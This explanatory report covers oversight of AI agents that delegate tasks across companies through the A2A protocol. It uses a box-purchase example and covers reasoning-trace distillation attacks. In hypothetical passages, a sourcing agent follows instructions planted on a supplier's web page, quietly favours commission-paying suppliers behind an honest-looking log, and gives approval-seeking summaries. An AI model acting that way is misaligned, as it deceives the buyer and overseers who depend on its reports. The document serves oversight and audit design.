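# Confidentiality and Oversight When AI Agents Delegate Work Across Companies

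## What is a delegation chain, and who needs to see into it?

A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs that takes a task from the person or organisation that requested it to the AI agent that finally carries it out. Since 2025, shared technical standards have let agents from different companies pass work to one another. The best known, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), does not require an agent to reveal how it reached its result, though the people who must check the work often need to know.

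### Agents, tools and hand-offs

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, decides what to do and acts through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a short structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a price lookup for a given item. The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. Many models also write out their working before they answer or act. This text, called the reasoning trace, is the closest thing to an explanation that an agent leaves behind, though it is not guaranteed to be true.

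Conventional software follows steps its programmers wrote, so an investigator can learn a lot from the code alone. Agents are less predictable. Mishra and Sharad (2026) point out in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that an agent may use different tools in a different order each time it receives the same request. It may also backtrack after failed attempts, split the job in unforeseen ways and start other agents to help.

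An agent that acts on a task from another agent is a subagent, whoever owns it. Some subagents run inside the same program as the agent that calls them. In *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Schifter (2026) describes an assistant at the cloud data company Eon in which a central agent picks among about twenty specialists, all running in one service. Eon later had to reach some agents outside that service, two of which were its own. It also wanted customers to be able to plug in agents built by their own teams, "whose source we will never see", as Schifter puts it. Handing work to such an agent crosses a vendor boundary, meaning that a different company runs the agent and the first company cannot inspect it at will.

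A company needs an agent interoperability protocol to call an unfamiliar company's agent. This is a shared standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange work. In A2A, one such protocol, the client agent requests work and the remote agent does it. The client agent reads the remote agent's published description, called an Agent Card, and sends a message to the remote agent, which returns either an answer or a task whose progress the client agent can follow.

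A2A is closely related to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for connecting AI systems with data sources and tools. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, distinguish MCP, which covers how an agent calls a capability, from A2A, which covers how one agent asks another to do work. Schifter's working rule at Eon is to ask who decides what the answer means. A database behind MCP returns rows that the calling agent has to interpret. A remote agent behind A2A chooses which tables to combine and how to define the measure, so it makes some of the judgements that would otherwise fall to the calling agent. The protocols also work together. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, notes that an A2A agent will usually call MCP tools to do its work, and A2A does not describe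 those calls to the client.

### A2A's history and adoption

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with backing from more than 50 technology companies, according to Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*. Until then, a company that wanted its agent to work with another company's had to write custom code for each pairing. In June 2025 Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding members. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a potential rival, merged into A2A that August.

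Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed on 12 March 2026. On 17 August, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that already housed MCP. According to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), neutral ownership helps keep A2A's partners together, because they include direct competitors who would be unlikely to stay if one of them controlled the project. In November 2026, Rijo listed 1.0.1 as the current stable release and 1.1 as a release candidate, a near-final version for testing.

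How widely companies use A2A is harder to establish, because the published figures cover backers and foundation members rather than users. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), from the same month, puts the number of backers at "over 100 technology companies". An organisation can back a standard without running any agents on it. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation grew from fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025 to more than 250, but the foundation has several projects, of which A2A is the latest.

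Download counts are a closer measure of use. According to the personal site veda.ng, A2A's software kit had about 14 million downloads from the Python package index in the 30 days to 9 August 2026, and MCP's had about 328 million. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the ratio of roughly 1 to 23 is more informative than either count.

The best independent count is far smaller. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million domains for an Agent Card at the standard public address and found 310 valid ones. Their method could not detect agents that companies offer only to chosen partners. It also required every field that version 1.0 makes mandatory, which would exclude many agents still on the older 0.3 format, as Eon was in August 2026.

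Private use certainly exists. The Agentic AI Foundation names Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps, and describes work by Google Cloud and PayPal on purchases in which shopping agents deal with merchants' agents. But the foundation promotes the protocol and gives no usage figures. Most likely, A2A now carries real work, mainly between parties that already know each other, and the open market in which agents hire strangers remains tiny. This is mildly good for oversight, because companies that know each other can agree on what records to keep before they exchange any tasks.

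### A purchase across three companies

Suppose a retailer, company A, needs a year's supply of shipping boxes. A buyer on its staff tells the company's AI purchasing agent to find a supplier. The purchasing agent hands the search to a sourcing agent run by company B. B's agent draws up a shortlist and asks an agent at company C for a credit check on the suppliers. C's agent replies to B's agent, which then recommends a supplier to A's agent. The recommended supplier charges 4% more than a rival.

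If the rival would charge $500,000 for the year, A is about to spend an extra $20,000. It would do so on the advice of an agent it cannot inspect, which relied on another agent that A may not know exists. The chain crosses two vendor boundaries, and B's agent is at both, as the remote agent for A and the client agent for C.

The more expensive supplier may be worth the extra money, because C's agent may have found that the rival is close to insolvency. But B may instead earn a commission from the more expensive supplier, or B's agent may have used an old price list or read a web page where the supplier had planted instructions for AI agents to prefer it. A's agent could receive the same recommendation in each case.

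An overseer is a person, organisation or automated monitor whose job is to check agents and stop them if necessary. This purchase has at least six overseers, and they do not all need the same information.

| Overseer | What it needs to know about the purchase |
|---|---|
| The user (A's buyer) | Is this the supplier I would have chosen, had I seen what the agents saw? |
| A's staff responsible for its agents | Did our agent keep to its instructions and budget, and should it go on using B? |
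| A's automated monitors | Is anything wrong that justifies stopping the order now? |
| The developer of the model inside an agent | Did the model misbehave in a way that will recur with other customers? |
| An outside auditor | Do the records at A, B and C support what each company says about the order? |
| A regulator | Did anyone break the law, and which company is responsible? |

These parties differ as much in when they need to look as in what they need to see. A monitor may have only seconds before the order goes out, while a regulator may arrive a year later and depend on whatever records the companies kept. The entry for the developer may also cover several companies, since A, B and C may each have built on a different firm's model.

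The buyer is probably the worst placed of the six to notice a failure, since a buyer who sees a supplier's name and a reasonable price has little reason to look further. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, asked users how noticeable various failures would be. Participants who thought a failure was plausible but said they had never experienced it rated it as less noticeable than participants who had. Some of those who reported never experiencing it may have done so without noticing.

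A record also does not help an overseer who cannot act on it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) audits 63 publicly available artefacts from the infrastructure around AI agents. It found that traces of what agents did were far easier to inspect than any means of contesting a result or recovering from an error. Companies may have better controls that they do not disclose. Still, if A's buyer can get B's records only after the boxes arrive, the buyer can use them to support a complaint but not to prevent the loss.

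### What, under whose authority, and why

The overseers' concerns come down to three questions: what did the agents do, under whose authority did they do it, and why?

One question in the example is what the agents did, including which suppliers B's agent considered, what it sent to C and what C's agent returned. Another is whether they had the authority to do it, which depends on whether the buyer's instruction allowed A's agent to show the order to B and whether B had the right to pass details on to C. Mishra and Sharad define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent. An agent can delegate again under that grant, so an overseer has to follow the authority through every hand-off. The remaining question is why B's agent preferred the more expensive supplier.

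Attribution means establishing which agent did what, and under whose authority. It depends largely on keeping the right records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every A2A interaction with the calling agent's identity, the task description, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. Such entries would provide much of the attribution needed in the boxes case, but they would not record why an agent acted as it did.

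Mishra and Sharad state the same limit for their own logging system. If planted text steers an agent into an action that nobody wanted, the system still attributes the action to the delegation under which the agent ran, and does not try to distinguish manipulation from error or intent. Sometimes a good record of actions does explain all or most of why an agent acted. For example, a reply in which C's agent rates the rival as near insolvency would satisfy most buyers. But an agent that quietly favours suppliers who pay B a commission might consult the same sources, request the same credit check and leave the same log as an agent with honest grounds.

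*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that when a supervisor asks for reasons, two agents can give the same one-line summary, though one summary is a true account and the other serves only to win approval. The true account would have been different if the facts had been different, but the supervisor cannot tell this from the words. The problem grows with the length of the chain. If B's agent writes that it chose the supplier "for reliability", A's agent can relay the phrase to the buyer, though neither A's agent nor the buyer can test it.

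Eon had a mild version of this problem. Its remote agents returned answers such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week", and the central agent repeated the number as fact. Readers could not tell which data it came from or what counted as success. The remote agents also did not receive the identity of the person asking, although Eon's definitions vary with who is asking. Eon wrote additions to pass on these details and the person's identity. Schifter says the method for passing on identity works because Eon owns both ends of the connection, but company A owns only one end in the box purchase.

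Overseers can use information that only B and C hold, sometimes including the reasoning of B's agent, but the companies may have commercial, legal or security reasons to keep it private. A2A is designed to let them do so. Under its principle of opaque execution, agents cooperate without sharing their thoughts, plans or tool implementations. Xiong and colleagues observe that this opacity attracts companies because it leaves each of them free to build and run its agents as it likes, but that it also makes it harder to debug and verify the agents' work and to assign liability.

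## What does the A2A protocol show a client, and what does it hide?

A2A gives a client agent a description of the remote agent, updates on the task's status, and the result. The remote agent may also send its reasoning, the names of its tools, and the identity of any other agent it called, but none of these is required.

Version 1.0.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a principle of opaque execution, under which agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". This wording means that company B does not have to disclose these things, but it does not forbid disclosure. The same sentence was already in version 0.2.1, before the stable release.

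The specification's rules use capitalised keywords from an older internet standard. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. The rules below come from version 1.0, because version 1.1 was still a release candidate in November 2026 and its rules could still change. Vendors were also still building for 1.0. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026), for example, give 1.0.0 as the protocol version for a connector released on 2 November.

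### One request, step by step

In the boxes purchase, the request from A's purchasing agent to B's sourcing agent goes through six steps.

| Step | What A sees | What B may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card: B's description of its agent | B MUST make one available. It MUST include a name, a description, a version, a list of skills and an address for requests. | The company that runs the agent, the model, the tools and any other agents involved |
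| Message: A's request, or a reply from B | Each message MUST have an ID, the sender's role and some content. | Where the content came from |
| Task: the record B opens for the job | B MAY open a task or MAY send a single message instead. A task MUST have an ID and a status. | The plan, and the history of messages |
| Task state | B MUST give a state from a fixed list, such as "working" or "completed". | An explanation of the state, and the time B recorded it |
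| Status updates | B MUST deliver updates in the order in which they arose. | Live updates altogether, in which case A has to keep asking |
| Artifact: the finished result | B SHOULD return results as artifacts and not as messages. An artifact MUST have an ID and some content. | Sources, rejected suppliers and reasons |

A's agent reads the card before it sends anything, and the card is largely B's advertisement for itself. Ghumare compares the sample requests that a card can list to product copy. B MAY give clients that log in a fuller card than the public one, and MAY vary it by client. B MAY also sign the card, which lets A check that nobody has altered it since, but the description may still be inaccurate.

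A gets more of a record if B opens a task than if B replies with a single message. A can use a task's ID to look up its state and results later. If B's agent replies "use supplier X", the exchange ends there, and A has no task ID, states or history. Direct replies are meant for "simple interactions", but the specification does not define simple, so B decides which to use.

The task states are coarse. A task in progress is "submitted" or "working", and one that has ended is "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". Two more states mark a task as paused until B's agent receives further input or an authorisation. A sees "working" whether B's agent is comparing prices, reading a web page with planted instructions or waiting for C's credit check. B's agent can add a note such as "checking suppliers' finances", but it does not have to, and it can reject a task without giving a reason. A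 can ask B to cancel the search, but B's agent may be unable to do so, and no rule requires B to cancel the work it has passed to C.

Live updates are more useful to an overseer. If B supports streaming, A's agent keeps a connection open and receives each update as it happens. B MAY serve several streams for the same task, and each stream MUST carry the same events in the same order. A could therefore give its automated monitor a separate stream. The monitor would then not depend on the purchasing agent's account of events, though it would still see only what B's agent sends.

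### What is left for an auditor

Suppose an auditor examines the boxes order six months later and asks B for the task's history. The history holds messages exchanged during the work, but the A2A Protocol specification lets B's agent decide which ones to keep. The history may lack brief progress notes and anything the agents exchanged before B opened the task. The specification allows B's agent to keep every important message, but A must not rely on this unless the two companies have agreed on it outside the protocol.

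If A's agent loses its streaming connection, it may miss status messages that B's agent sends before it reconnects. The specification therefore forbids treating messages as a reliable way to deliver critical information. If B's agent reported in a status message that the rival's price list was three months old, A might never receive the warning, and B would have broken no rule. The warning would be safer in the artifact, which A can fetch with the task for as long as B keeps it.

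The specification sets no minimum period for keeping tasks, and its "task not found" error explicitly covers tasks that an agent has completed and then purged. Ghumare warns that A2A's software development kits store tasks in working memory by default, so a restart erases every task unless the developer has connected a database. Agents SHOULD provide audit trails for sensitive operations, but the specification names no one entitled to read them.

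A's auditor may also be unable to see the task. B MUST check on every request whether the caller may see it, using criteria that B sets, which may depend on the user, the user's role, the project or the company. If the task does not exist or the caller may not see it, B MUST return a "not found" error and SHOULD NOT let the caller work out which of the two applies. Otherwise an outsider could learn which tasks exist by trying one ID after another. But the same rule prevents A's auditor from distinguishing a deleted task from one that B's system will not show to an unfamiliar account, so A would have to arrange the auditor's access in advance.

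The simplest remedy is for A to keep its own copy of everything its agent sends and receives. This copy is easy to keep because the messages pass through A's systems anyway, and it survives any deletion at B. However, it cannot include information that B never sent. Testing whether B's agent follows the specification would not provide that missing information either. Ghumare recommends the A2A Inspector, a tool that displays an agent's raw messages beside a validation report, but an agent that keeps almost no history could pass such a test because the specification allows it.

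### How C can stay invisible

When B's agent asks C's agent for a credit check, B becomes the client in a second A2A exchange. C's agent creates a task and generates an ID for it. The field tables in the A2A Protocol specification include no field for B to tell A that B has passed on part of the work, whether in cards, tasks, messages or artifacts. The closest is an optional list of other task IDs that a message refers to for context. B could put the ID of C's task there, or name C in the free-form metadata, but no rule requires B to do either.

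B's replies to A do not show that C contributed. Each message has the role "agent", whether B's agent wrote the text or copied it from C's. So if B's recommendation includes the sentence "the rival is close to insolvency", A cannot tell from the protocol's required fields that the judgement came from another company.

C may not know about A either, because its agent receives the request from B and no required field names A or the buyer who wanted the boxes. Only B necessarily knows both halves of the chain. An optional traceability extension is one attempt to link the records of the two halves, but B would have to adopt it.

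Even if A discovered C's involvement and obtained the ID of C's task, it might not be able to look the task up. A is not C's client, so C MUST refuse the request unless its access rules admit A. This rule protects C's customers from one another, but here it also keeps A from seeing work done for A's order.

### What the specification forbids

The A2A Protocol specification prohibits a few kinds of disclosure. B MUST NOT reveal the existence of anything the client is not authorized to see, such as another customer's tasks. Logs MUST NOT contain sensitive information, such as passwords or personal data, unless it is needed and properly protected. The specification also recommends that Agent Cards SHOULD NOT include internal implementation details. This is sensible because anyone may be able to download a card, but it does not apply to what B tells a client during a task.

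B can still explain its recommendation under these rules. A message or an artifact can hold text, files or structured data, so B could attach its agent's complete reasoning trace, a list of the tools the agent used and C's credit report. A2A allows B to share the report, but B's contract with C might forbid it.

The protocol therefore does not justify B in withholding an explanation or A in demanding one. The two companies have to agree on whether B must provide one, ideally before the first task.

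Version 0.2.1 of the A2A Protocol specification reserved a setting for a future feature that would expose a detailed history of a task's state changes. The feature would have shown A when B's agent paused or resumed, but not why. In version 1.0, the table of capabilities no longer lists the setting, although the sample Agent Card still shows it, switched off.

### Asking for more through extensions

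An extension is an optional addition to the protocol, identified by a web address. B lists the extensions its agent supports in the Agent Card, and A's agent requests the ones it wants to use. The A2A Protocol specification gives the example of an extension for citations. Its sample artifact, a summary about climate change, includes a source's title, authors and web address, the date of access and the relevant passage. In the boxes case, a similar extension could show A which price list B's agent relied on and when the agent read it.

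Extensions could also cover reasoning or the names of subcontractors, much as Eon's additions cover definitions and the user's identity. But when two separate companies are involved, both have to agree to use the extension.

Extensions give B more control than A. B can mark an extension as required in its agent's card, and the agent MUST then return an error to any client that does not support it. A cannot require an extension of B in the same way. If A's agent asks for a version of an extension that B's agent lacks, B's agent SHOULD ignore that request and continue the task. A could therefore ask for citations and receive an ordinary answer without them.

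A can protect itself by reading the card first and refusing to hire an agent that does not offer the extension. It should also check each reply, since messages and artifacts have a field that lists the extensions they use. A's influence will depend on how much B wants its business and on whether other sourcing agents offer more.

### When B's agent needs permission

The other time a client can see into a remote agent's work is when the agent needs authorisation to continue, such as a credential to call another agent or a person's approval for a destructive action. The agent can ask its client for help by moving the task to the authorisation-required state. It MUST then attach a message explaining what authorisation it needs, unless the parties have already settled the details elsewhere or through an extension.

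Suppose C will not run a credit check until the company that wants the boxes has consented. C's agent puts its task with B into the authorisation-required state. The protocol allows B's agent to do the same with its own task for A, and A's agent then asks the buyer. The request can travel back up the whole delegation chain this way. This is one of the few points in the protocol where A might learn about C, and it comes before the check, while A can still refuse.

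But B has several ways to avoid the disclosure. The A2A Protocol specification describes the state as a fallback, since an agent may have other ways to get permission, such as messaging a person directly. B could also give C the authorisation itself, without telling A. If B does ask A, it must say which authorisation it needs, but it doesn't have to explain why the credit check is worthwhile. The specification also allows B's agent to resume work as soon as it receives the credential, without waiting for another message from A, so A may not notice that work has restarted.

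Ghumare reports that, under the specification, an agent must not treat the authorisation-required state as permission, or assume that a credential granted during one pause covers later messages in the same task. So if the buyer consents to a credit check on one supplier, B's agent cannot take this as consent to its next action. Passing credentials along a chain of companies is a separate problem, because every agent that relays a credential may be able to read it.

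The state is most useful to A's overseers as a checkpoint. When a monitor receives "need consent to run a credit check on supplier Y", the task is paused and the monitor has a specific request to assess. A and B could agree that certain actions, such as sharing the order with another company, will always trigger this state.

### Reasoning that travelled over A2A

A2A can carry reasoning without any special extension. For example, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source toolkit for building agents, sends reasoning over A2A as text marked as a "thought". In *A2A client renders thought parts together with final user-facing response*, the user EliavShbt reported that whenever a remote ADK agent sent a reply in several parts, the client ran the agent's internal reasoning and final answer together and showed both to the user. The reasoning was in a separate part of the reply, and its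 metadata labeled it as a thought.

EliavShbt wanted the client to hide the reasoning. On 3 March 2026, an outside contributor, OiPunk (2026), proposed in *fix* that the client remove thoughts from any reply that also contained an answer. Replies containing only thoughts would stay unchanged, because they normally report progress while the agent is still working. An automated reviewer objected that the user would still see a final reply if it contained only thoughts. OiPunk had deliberately allowed this because the user would otherwise get an empty reply.

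Google did change ADK's client that month, though apparently not in this way. Google's notes for ADK 1.27.0 list a new implementation of the client and a fix that helps it recognise reasoning by carrying the thought label over from A2A metadata into ADK's own format. Neither those notes nor Google's *Releases* (2026) for versions 1.30.0 to 2.1.0 list OiPunk's proposed filter, so it is unclear whether Google adopted it.

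A company that wants to keep its agent's reasoning secret has to remove it before sending the reply. If A's client filters out the thoughts instead, A's buyer does not see them, but B's reasoning has already reached A's computers, and A can log it before the filter runs. If A's monitor reads only the filtered version, A discards evidence that it already holds. Other agents may not see the reasoning either, because in 2025 Google changed ADK to leave thoughts out when it gives one agent's output to another as context.

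Text labelled as a thought may also not be the model's reasoning. According to OiPunk, ADK's client marks everything it receives from a task in progress as a thought, which would include a plain progress note. ADK's *a2a extension* documentation describes a newer implementation that no longer wrongly converts remote agents' outputs into thoughts. An overseer who collected every part labelled as a thought could get a mixture of reasoning, progress reports and mislabelled answers.

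Google deliberately built disclosure of agents' thoughts into another A2A product. *Building agents with the ADK and the new Interactions API* (Smith, Zhou and Blount, 2025) describes software that lets A2A clients use Google's hosted models and agents as if they were ordinary remote agents. The software converts both the thoughts and the answers of these models and agents into standard A2A task events. In one example, the client requests summaries of a Gemini model's thinking. A summary reveals less than the full trace, and the client has to trust whoever produced it, but a company that refuses to share the trace could still offer a summary.

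### How MCP and other protocols compare

MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools and data, lets the caller see more of the work than A2A does. If A's agent used MCP to consult a price database and a credit-check service, it would choose each query, receive each result and do the reasoning that connects them. A could log all of this without anyone's permission.

Under MCP, the database's code and the credit service's method of scoring suppliers would still be hidden from A. A service behind MCP could also run its own agent, and A might see no more of that agent than it sees of B's. But when A delegates the comparison of suppliers through A2A, the record of how B's agent compared them stays with B.

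A2A does not report a remote agent's MCP calls to the client, so a chain that uses both protocols has a gap in its records. Ghumare notes that developers complain about this gap, because each layer has its own monitoring.

Other protocols offer little alternative to A2A. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, once the obvious comparison, is now part of A2A. According to Ghumare, Google Cloud and PayPal's work on agent purchases handles payment authorisation in a separate protocol that runs alongside A2A. A record of payment authorisation could help show that the buyer approved a payment for the boxes, but it would not explain why B's agent preferred the more expensive supplier.

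A could avoid much of the problem by querying the underlying services itself through MCP instead of using B's agent. But A would then have to do the sourcing work it wanted to delegate, and B would have to give A access to supplier data that B may regard as its most valuable asset.

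## Why do companies hide their agents' workings from one another?

Companies hide their agents' workings to protect trade secrets, models and private data, to give attackers less information to exploit, and to stay free to change their systems. Most of these reasons justify withholding this information from a customer or a rival, but few justify withholding it from an auditor who is bound to secrecy.

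In *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* on IBM's website, Caballar and Stryker argue that A2A's opacity helps preserve data privacy and intellectual property. They don't distinguish among outsiders, though company B could keep a fact from its counterparty, A, and still show it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Trade secrets

B's sourcing agent works from a prompt, the standing instructions that B's staff wrote. The prompt may explain how B scores suppliers, and the agent's memory may hold B's supplier list and negotiated discounts. With this information, A could do its own sourcing and stop paying B.

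A reasoning trace could reveal much of this even if B never showed anyone the prompt, because an agent comparing suppliers tends to restate its criteria and figures as it works. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) note in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that traces often contain far more sensitive information than the final output, including tool results and user data.

So B has a good reason to withhold the trace from A, but a much weaker one to withhold the grounds for a single recommendation. B can tell A that the rival did badly in a credit check without revealing how it ranks every other supplier. Trade secrecy is also a poor excuse for hiding a commission that the recommended supplier pays B, though B might call the commission commercially sensitive. If B says nothing, A cannot tell whether B is protecting a method or hiding a conflict of interest. *Intelligent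 AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) connects the risk of such concealment to the principal-agent problem, in which someone hired to act for another has different aims and may withhold information.

An auditor could tell, and it has no use for B's supplier list unless it also works for B's competitors. B can reasonably ask whether it does before opening its records.

### Copying a model through its reasoning

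Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when a rival covertly distils them. Reasoning traces are valuable for distillation because they show the steps as well as the answer. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls them a prime target.

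Anthropic says OpenAI has warned of such copying since early 2025. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives far higher figures.

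| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign directly targeted Claude's reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Alibaba then trained its Qwen models on the transcripts.

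These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names and supports limits on their access to chips. But others report the same pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in early July 2026, to extract its models' reasoning. In a joint advisory on distillation, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) list extracting reasoning among Chinese developers' tactics. Large-scale copying almost certainly takes place.

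It is less clear how much a developer gains by hiding the full trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents protecting exact traces as important for cyber safety. O'Shei (2026) summarises the experiment behind this claim in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those that learned from exact traces outperformed those that learned from high-level summaries. The students also received a little reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes.

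Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues reached a different result in mathematics in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They had a weak model reconstruct plausible reasoning from a stronger model's summaries and answers. They then trained a student model on the reconstructions and afterward applied reinforcement learning. The student improved about as much as one trained on the original reasoning traces. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a related method, one variant of which needs only the final answers.

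Both findings may be right, because Javaheri and colleagues used small student models and mathematical problems, while OpenAI tested longer technical work with only light further training. Hiding the full trace probably makes copying slower and more expensive, but a competitor with enough computing power can make up at least part of the difference.

The argument is even weaker for the boxes purchase, because A wants boxes and one order would give it only one trace. The campaigns above involved hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges. C has more to fear, because its credit-checking agent might use a custom model tuned for financial data analysis, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that a commercial competitor could target such a model. Traces can also spread beyond the company that first receives them. Anthropic reports that intermediaries logged their users' exchanges with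 Claude and sold them, and that another Chinese company, SenseTime, then bought transcripts from vendors.

B and C therefore have reason to refuse a customer years of complete traces covering every task. That reason hardly applies to an auditor who reads fifty traces and keeps none. An automated monitor that stores every trace is a harder case, because its archive would make a good training set for anyone who stole it.

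### What company B never receives

B may be unable to show A its agent's full reasoning because B may never have had it. Many companies build agents on a model they reach through an API, a connection that lets their program send requests to the model developer's computers and get replies. The largest developers withhold the model's raw reasoning from these business customers too.

Anthropic's API returns a "thinking signature", which Anthropic's systems use to look up the raw reasoning in later calls. Claude also summarises its reasoning before it responds, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. OpenAI calls the hidden text "protected reasoning" and describes it as the model's internal record for working through a task. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Gemini's traces are "typically summarized" before they reach users.

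Panfilov and colleagues examined what customers of all three developers received as of July 2026. The readable part of the reasoning was either missing or heavily summarised. Customers also received a block of encrypted text, which they have to send back with their next request so that the model can continue from the same point. This way the developer doesn't have to store the reasoning itself, and the encryption lets it detect tampering. B can therefore keep a block for each step of its agent's work on the boxes order without being able to read any of them.

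The blocks did not fully protect the hidden reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found a way to recover it from models of all three developers, and Anthropic caught Moonshot and DeepSeek using a similar technique. The developers have since tightened their defences. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's newer methods cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

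Some of these defences also hinder honest record-keeping. According to O'Shei, OpenAI now scans the inputs a model writes for its tools to detect leaked reasoning. If B built a logging tool and told its agent to copy its full reasoning there, the scan would probably block the copy. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning text and need it to trace what went wrong in complex automated work.

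Another defence could affect the recommendation itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, as a busy sourcing agent might in its first week. If a developer wrongly suspected B, an altered answer could lead the agent to choose the wrong supplier without A or B knowing.

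B can still keep the prompt, the summaries, every tool call and result, and its messages to C. It can also run an open model on its own computers and see the full trace, though it might have to use a weaker model. Javaheri and colleagues ran an open model this way for part of their study because they needed full traces for comparison. Before signing a contract, A can at least ask which arrangement B uses and what B's developer lets it see.

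### Attackers and private data

Exposing an agent's workings can also help people manipulate it. If a supplier that plants instructions on its web page could read B's prompt and a few traces, it would learn which claims raise its score and which tricks the agent ignores.

Attackers can learn a lot without such help. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Anthropic also argues that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable, because AI makes unfamiliar systems easy for intruders to understand. Secrecy delays attackers for a while, but B needs defences that still work once an attacker knows about them.

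This is mainly a reason not to publish an agent's workings. It applies to A only to the extent that A might leak them. It hardly applies to a competent auditor, who might find the weakness before an attacker does. Passwords and access keys are an exception, since no overseer needs to read them to judge a recommendation.

Private data is a more serious matter. B's agent may have stored what A's competitors pay for boxes, or the names and phone numbers of suppliers' staff. Panfilov and colleagues show that such material gets into reasoning. They decoded 315,320 encrypted blocks that developers had posted publicly, mostly without knowing what was inside, and found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data, or about one item of personal data per 860 blocks. In some cases the data came from the model's memory, and the user had never typed it. Some users had tried to clean their logs before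 sharing them, but could not read the encrypted text to check it.

B should therefore not give A raw traces, and even an auditor should see only the personal data that the audit requires. B can reduce the problem by keeping each client's data in a separate memory. If its agent cannot explain A's order without exposing another client's prices, B has probably mixed data it should have kept separate.

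Opacity can also hide a breach of privacy. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests. One engineer who thought they were using Kimi exposed internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies. Moonshot's customers could not see which model did the work, so they could not object to where their data went.

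### Freedom to change

If A's software relies only on B's published interface, B can switch models, rewrite its prompt or replace C without breaking anything at A. This separation is a long-standing principle of software design and an advantage of A2A. If A's monitor depended on the exact wording of B's traces, a routine update at B could set off false alarms or silence real ones.

But the principle only requires that A not build on details that may change, so B doesn't have to keep them secret. B could disclose them and warn that they are temporary, as software companies often do with experimental features.

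A's overseers should hear about changes to B's agent. If A tests the agent in January and B gives it a different model in March, the January results are weak evidence of how the agent will behave when it recommends the box supplier in June. B could announce the date and nature of a change without publishing the agent's prompt.

### Who has to be kept out

The table sets out how far each reason reaches in the boxes purchase.

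| Reason for secrecy | Towards A, the counterparty | Towards the public | Towards an auditor bound to secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Yes, for methods and supplier lists | Yes | No, unless the auditor also serves B's rivals |
| Distillation | Yes, for full traces in bulk | Yes | No, for a sample |
| Attackers | Partly, since A might leak | Yes | No, except for passwords and keys |
| Personal data and other clients' data | Yes | Yes | Partly: only what the audit needs |
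| Freedom to change | No | No | No |

The first three reasons justify secrecy towards the counterparty and the wider world, but not towards a suitable auditor. A model developer could draw the same distinction. OpenAI or Anthropic has a reason to withhold traces from B, because B is a customer who might secretly use them to distill the developer's model. That reason is much weaker for an auditor the developer has vetted.

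### The case for opacity, and a reply

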